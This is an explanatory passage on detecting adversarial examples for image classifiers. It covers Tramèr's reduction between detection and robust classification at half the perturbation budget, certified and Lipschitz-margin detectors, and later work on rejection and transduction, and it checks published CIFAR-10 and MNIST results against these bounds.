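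The same check applies to newer detectors. Lapid and colleagues reported that no more than 6% of detector-aware attacks succeeded at a 5% false positive rate with a budget of 16/255. This implies a classifier that beats the record robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, unless their CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled more than about 14% of clean images. Their results had already failed two simpler checks, so a weak attack is the more likely explanation.

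*Learning to Verify* raises no such suspicion. Its detector caught 38.8% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at 5% FPR and a budget of 8/255. The formula gives at least 34% minus the clean error, far below the 79% a classifier had reached at 4/255 by 2021.

### Certified detectors

Certified methods come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, so a weak attack cannot inflate their results. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021, both tested on CIFAR-10.

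| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The two results agree to within two percentage points, as expected if detecting attacks at a given distance is about as hard as classifying them correctly at half that distance. This evidence is suggestive but comes from one pair of methods at two budgets. Tramèr also considers the theorem less informative here because, with unlimited computing time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every possible change. A slow classifier that beat the certified record would therefore not be surprising.

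Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, set out to make certified detection fast enough for real use. They start from the margin q, the lead of the top class over the runner-up, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's output can change as the image changes. If an attacker moves x to x̂ by an L2 distance of at most ε and changes the label, then

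q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x).

The clean margin q(x) is unknown but cannot be negative, so every successful adversarial example has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. The detector flags all images with a margin below this bound. For a network with L = 1 and a budget of ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71.

On a CIFAR-10 network built with a known Lipschitz constant, this rule caught every attack, as the proof guarantees. Its false positive rate was 10.5% at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. These rates are high partly because the guarantee covers attacks on every clean image, including those the detector would reject. Tramèr's measure already counts such images as failures. A detector that only had to protect the images it accepts could use half the threshold, because the clean margins of those images are at least as large as the halved threshold. By the inequality, the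 threshold used for a budget of 0.5, which flags 58.5% of clean images, would then be enough for a budget of 1.0.

Ordinary networks have no useful known Lipschitz constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their two detectors flagged every attack the researchers tried, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 83% of the adversarial images, depending on the detector and the budget. Researchers can measure this share in a test because they have the clean originals, but a defender does not have them and so cannot tell which detections the guarantee covers. One detector had a false positive rate of 93.6% at a budget of 0.5. After adversarial training of the classifier, that rate fell to 32.2%, while the detection rate stayed at 99% or more. This fits the converse theorem, in which a more robust classifier yields a better detector.

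### Does more computing time buy robustness?

If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, either its designers have made a major advance in robust classification or their results are wrong. Tramèr's theorem does not establish which. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so it is no surprise that a robust classifier exists, but a method for building one from existing data would be surprising, even if it were slow.

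That surprise depends on the assumption that unlimited computing time during classification would not make current methods much more robust, which Tramèr states but cannot prove. If it would, a detector could be as good as reported, and the slow classifier it implies would not be surprising. Tramèr offers two pieces of evidence. For one artificial task, theorists have proved that robust classification needs more training data however much computation is available. And on CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so its failures on new images do not seem to come from a lack of computing power.

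Newer results make the distinction between data and computation less clear. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer partly on images generated by a diffusion model. In a shorter training run, its robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255 rose from 56.85% with only the original photographs to 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. The improvement came from computing new images rather than taking more photographs, but this computation happened before or during training, whereas the classifier in Tramèr's proof does its extra computation after it receives the image.

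In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task in which a defender who computes further after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of a limited size. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and the task is generative, meaning that each input has many acceptable answers. The result shows that Tramèr's assumption cannot hold for all learning problems, but it may still hold for image classification.

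The theorem does not apply to some problems. Its proof needs the triangle inequality, which fails if an attack's size is measured as the area of the smallest single patch that covers every changed pixel. An attacker could put one small patch in the top left corner of an image and then another in the bottom right. Each step is small, but a single patch covering both changes would have to span the whole image.

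### Replies and extensions

The theorem seems to have no published rebuttal, and later papers mostly cite or extend it. Some leave out its qualifications. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) describes detection and robust classification as equivalent problems "with the same difficulty", without mentioning the factor of two or the computing time. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) define detection and mitigation differently, as a contest between a defender and an attacker with limited resources. They also find the two equivalent for classification, but not for generative tasks.

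In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to robust accuracy with detection because it does not penalize a system for rejecting images with even the tiniest changes. A self-driving car that rejects a barely altered speed limit sign may need a person to take over. In their example, a method called CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version changed by 0.02 or less.

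Their own measure counts rejection as a failure for changes up to a share α of the budget. For two-class problems, they prove that a detector which rejects images within δε of a classifier's boundary has an error no higher than the classifier's robust error at

ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε).

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this gives Tramèr's distance of ε/2. If the system must correctly label images changed by up to half the budget, the best choice is δ = 1/4 and the distance rises to 3ε/4. The option to reject then increases the classifier's robust distance by a third instead of doubling it. If rejection always counts as a failure, the option gives no advantage.

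Chen and colleagues built a practical version that runs ten steps of PGD on each incoming image and rejects it if the label changes. They limited the search to about 1.4/255 so that the detector would reject only about 5% of correctly classified clean images. Against detector-aware attacks on CIFAR-10, the best version had a robust accuracy with detection of 57% at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255. Using a classifier trained in the same way and rejecting images it classified with low confidence gave 50% and 15%. The improvement is modest, and the results are far below the levels implied by most of the detectors in Tramèr's survey.

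Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combine rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test images, including altered ones, before choosing a classifier. In theory, if the classes are far enough apart for transduction alone to handle changes of size ε, adding rejection can extend this to 3ε, although their procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier. Their practical system reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and they compare this with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget. Tramèr's factor of two suggests comparing it instead with classifiers at 4/255, the best of which already reached about 79%.
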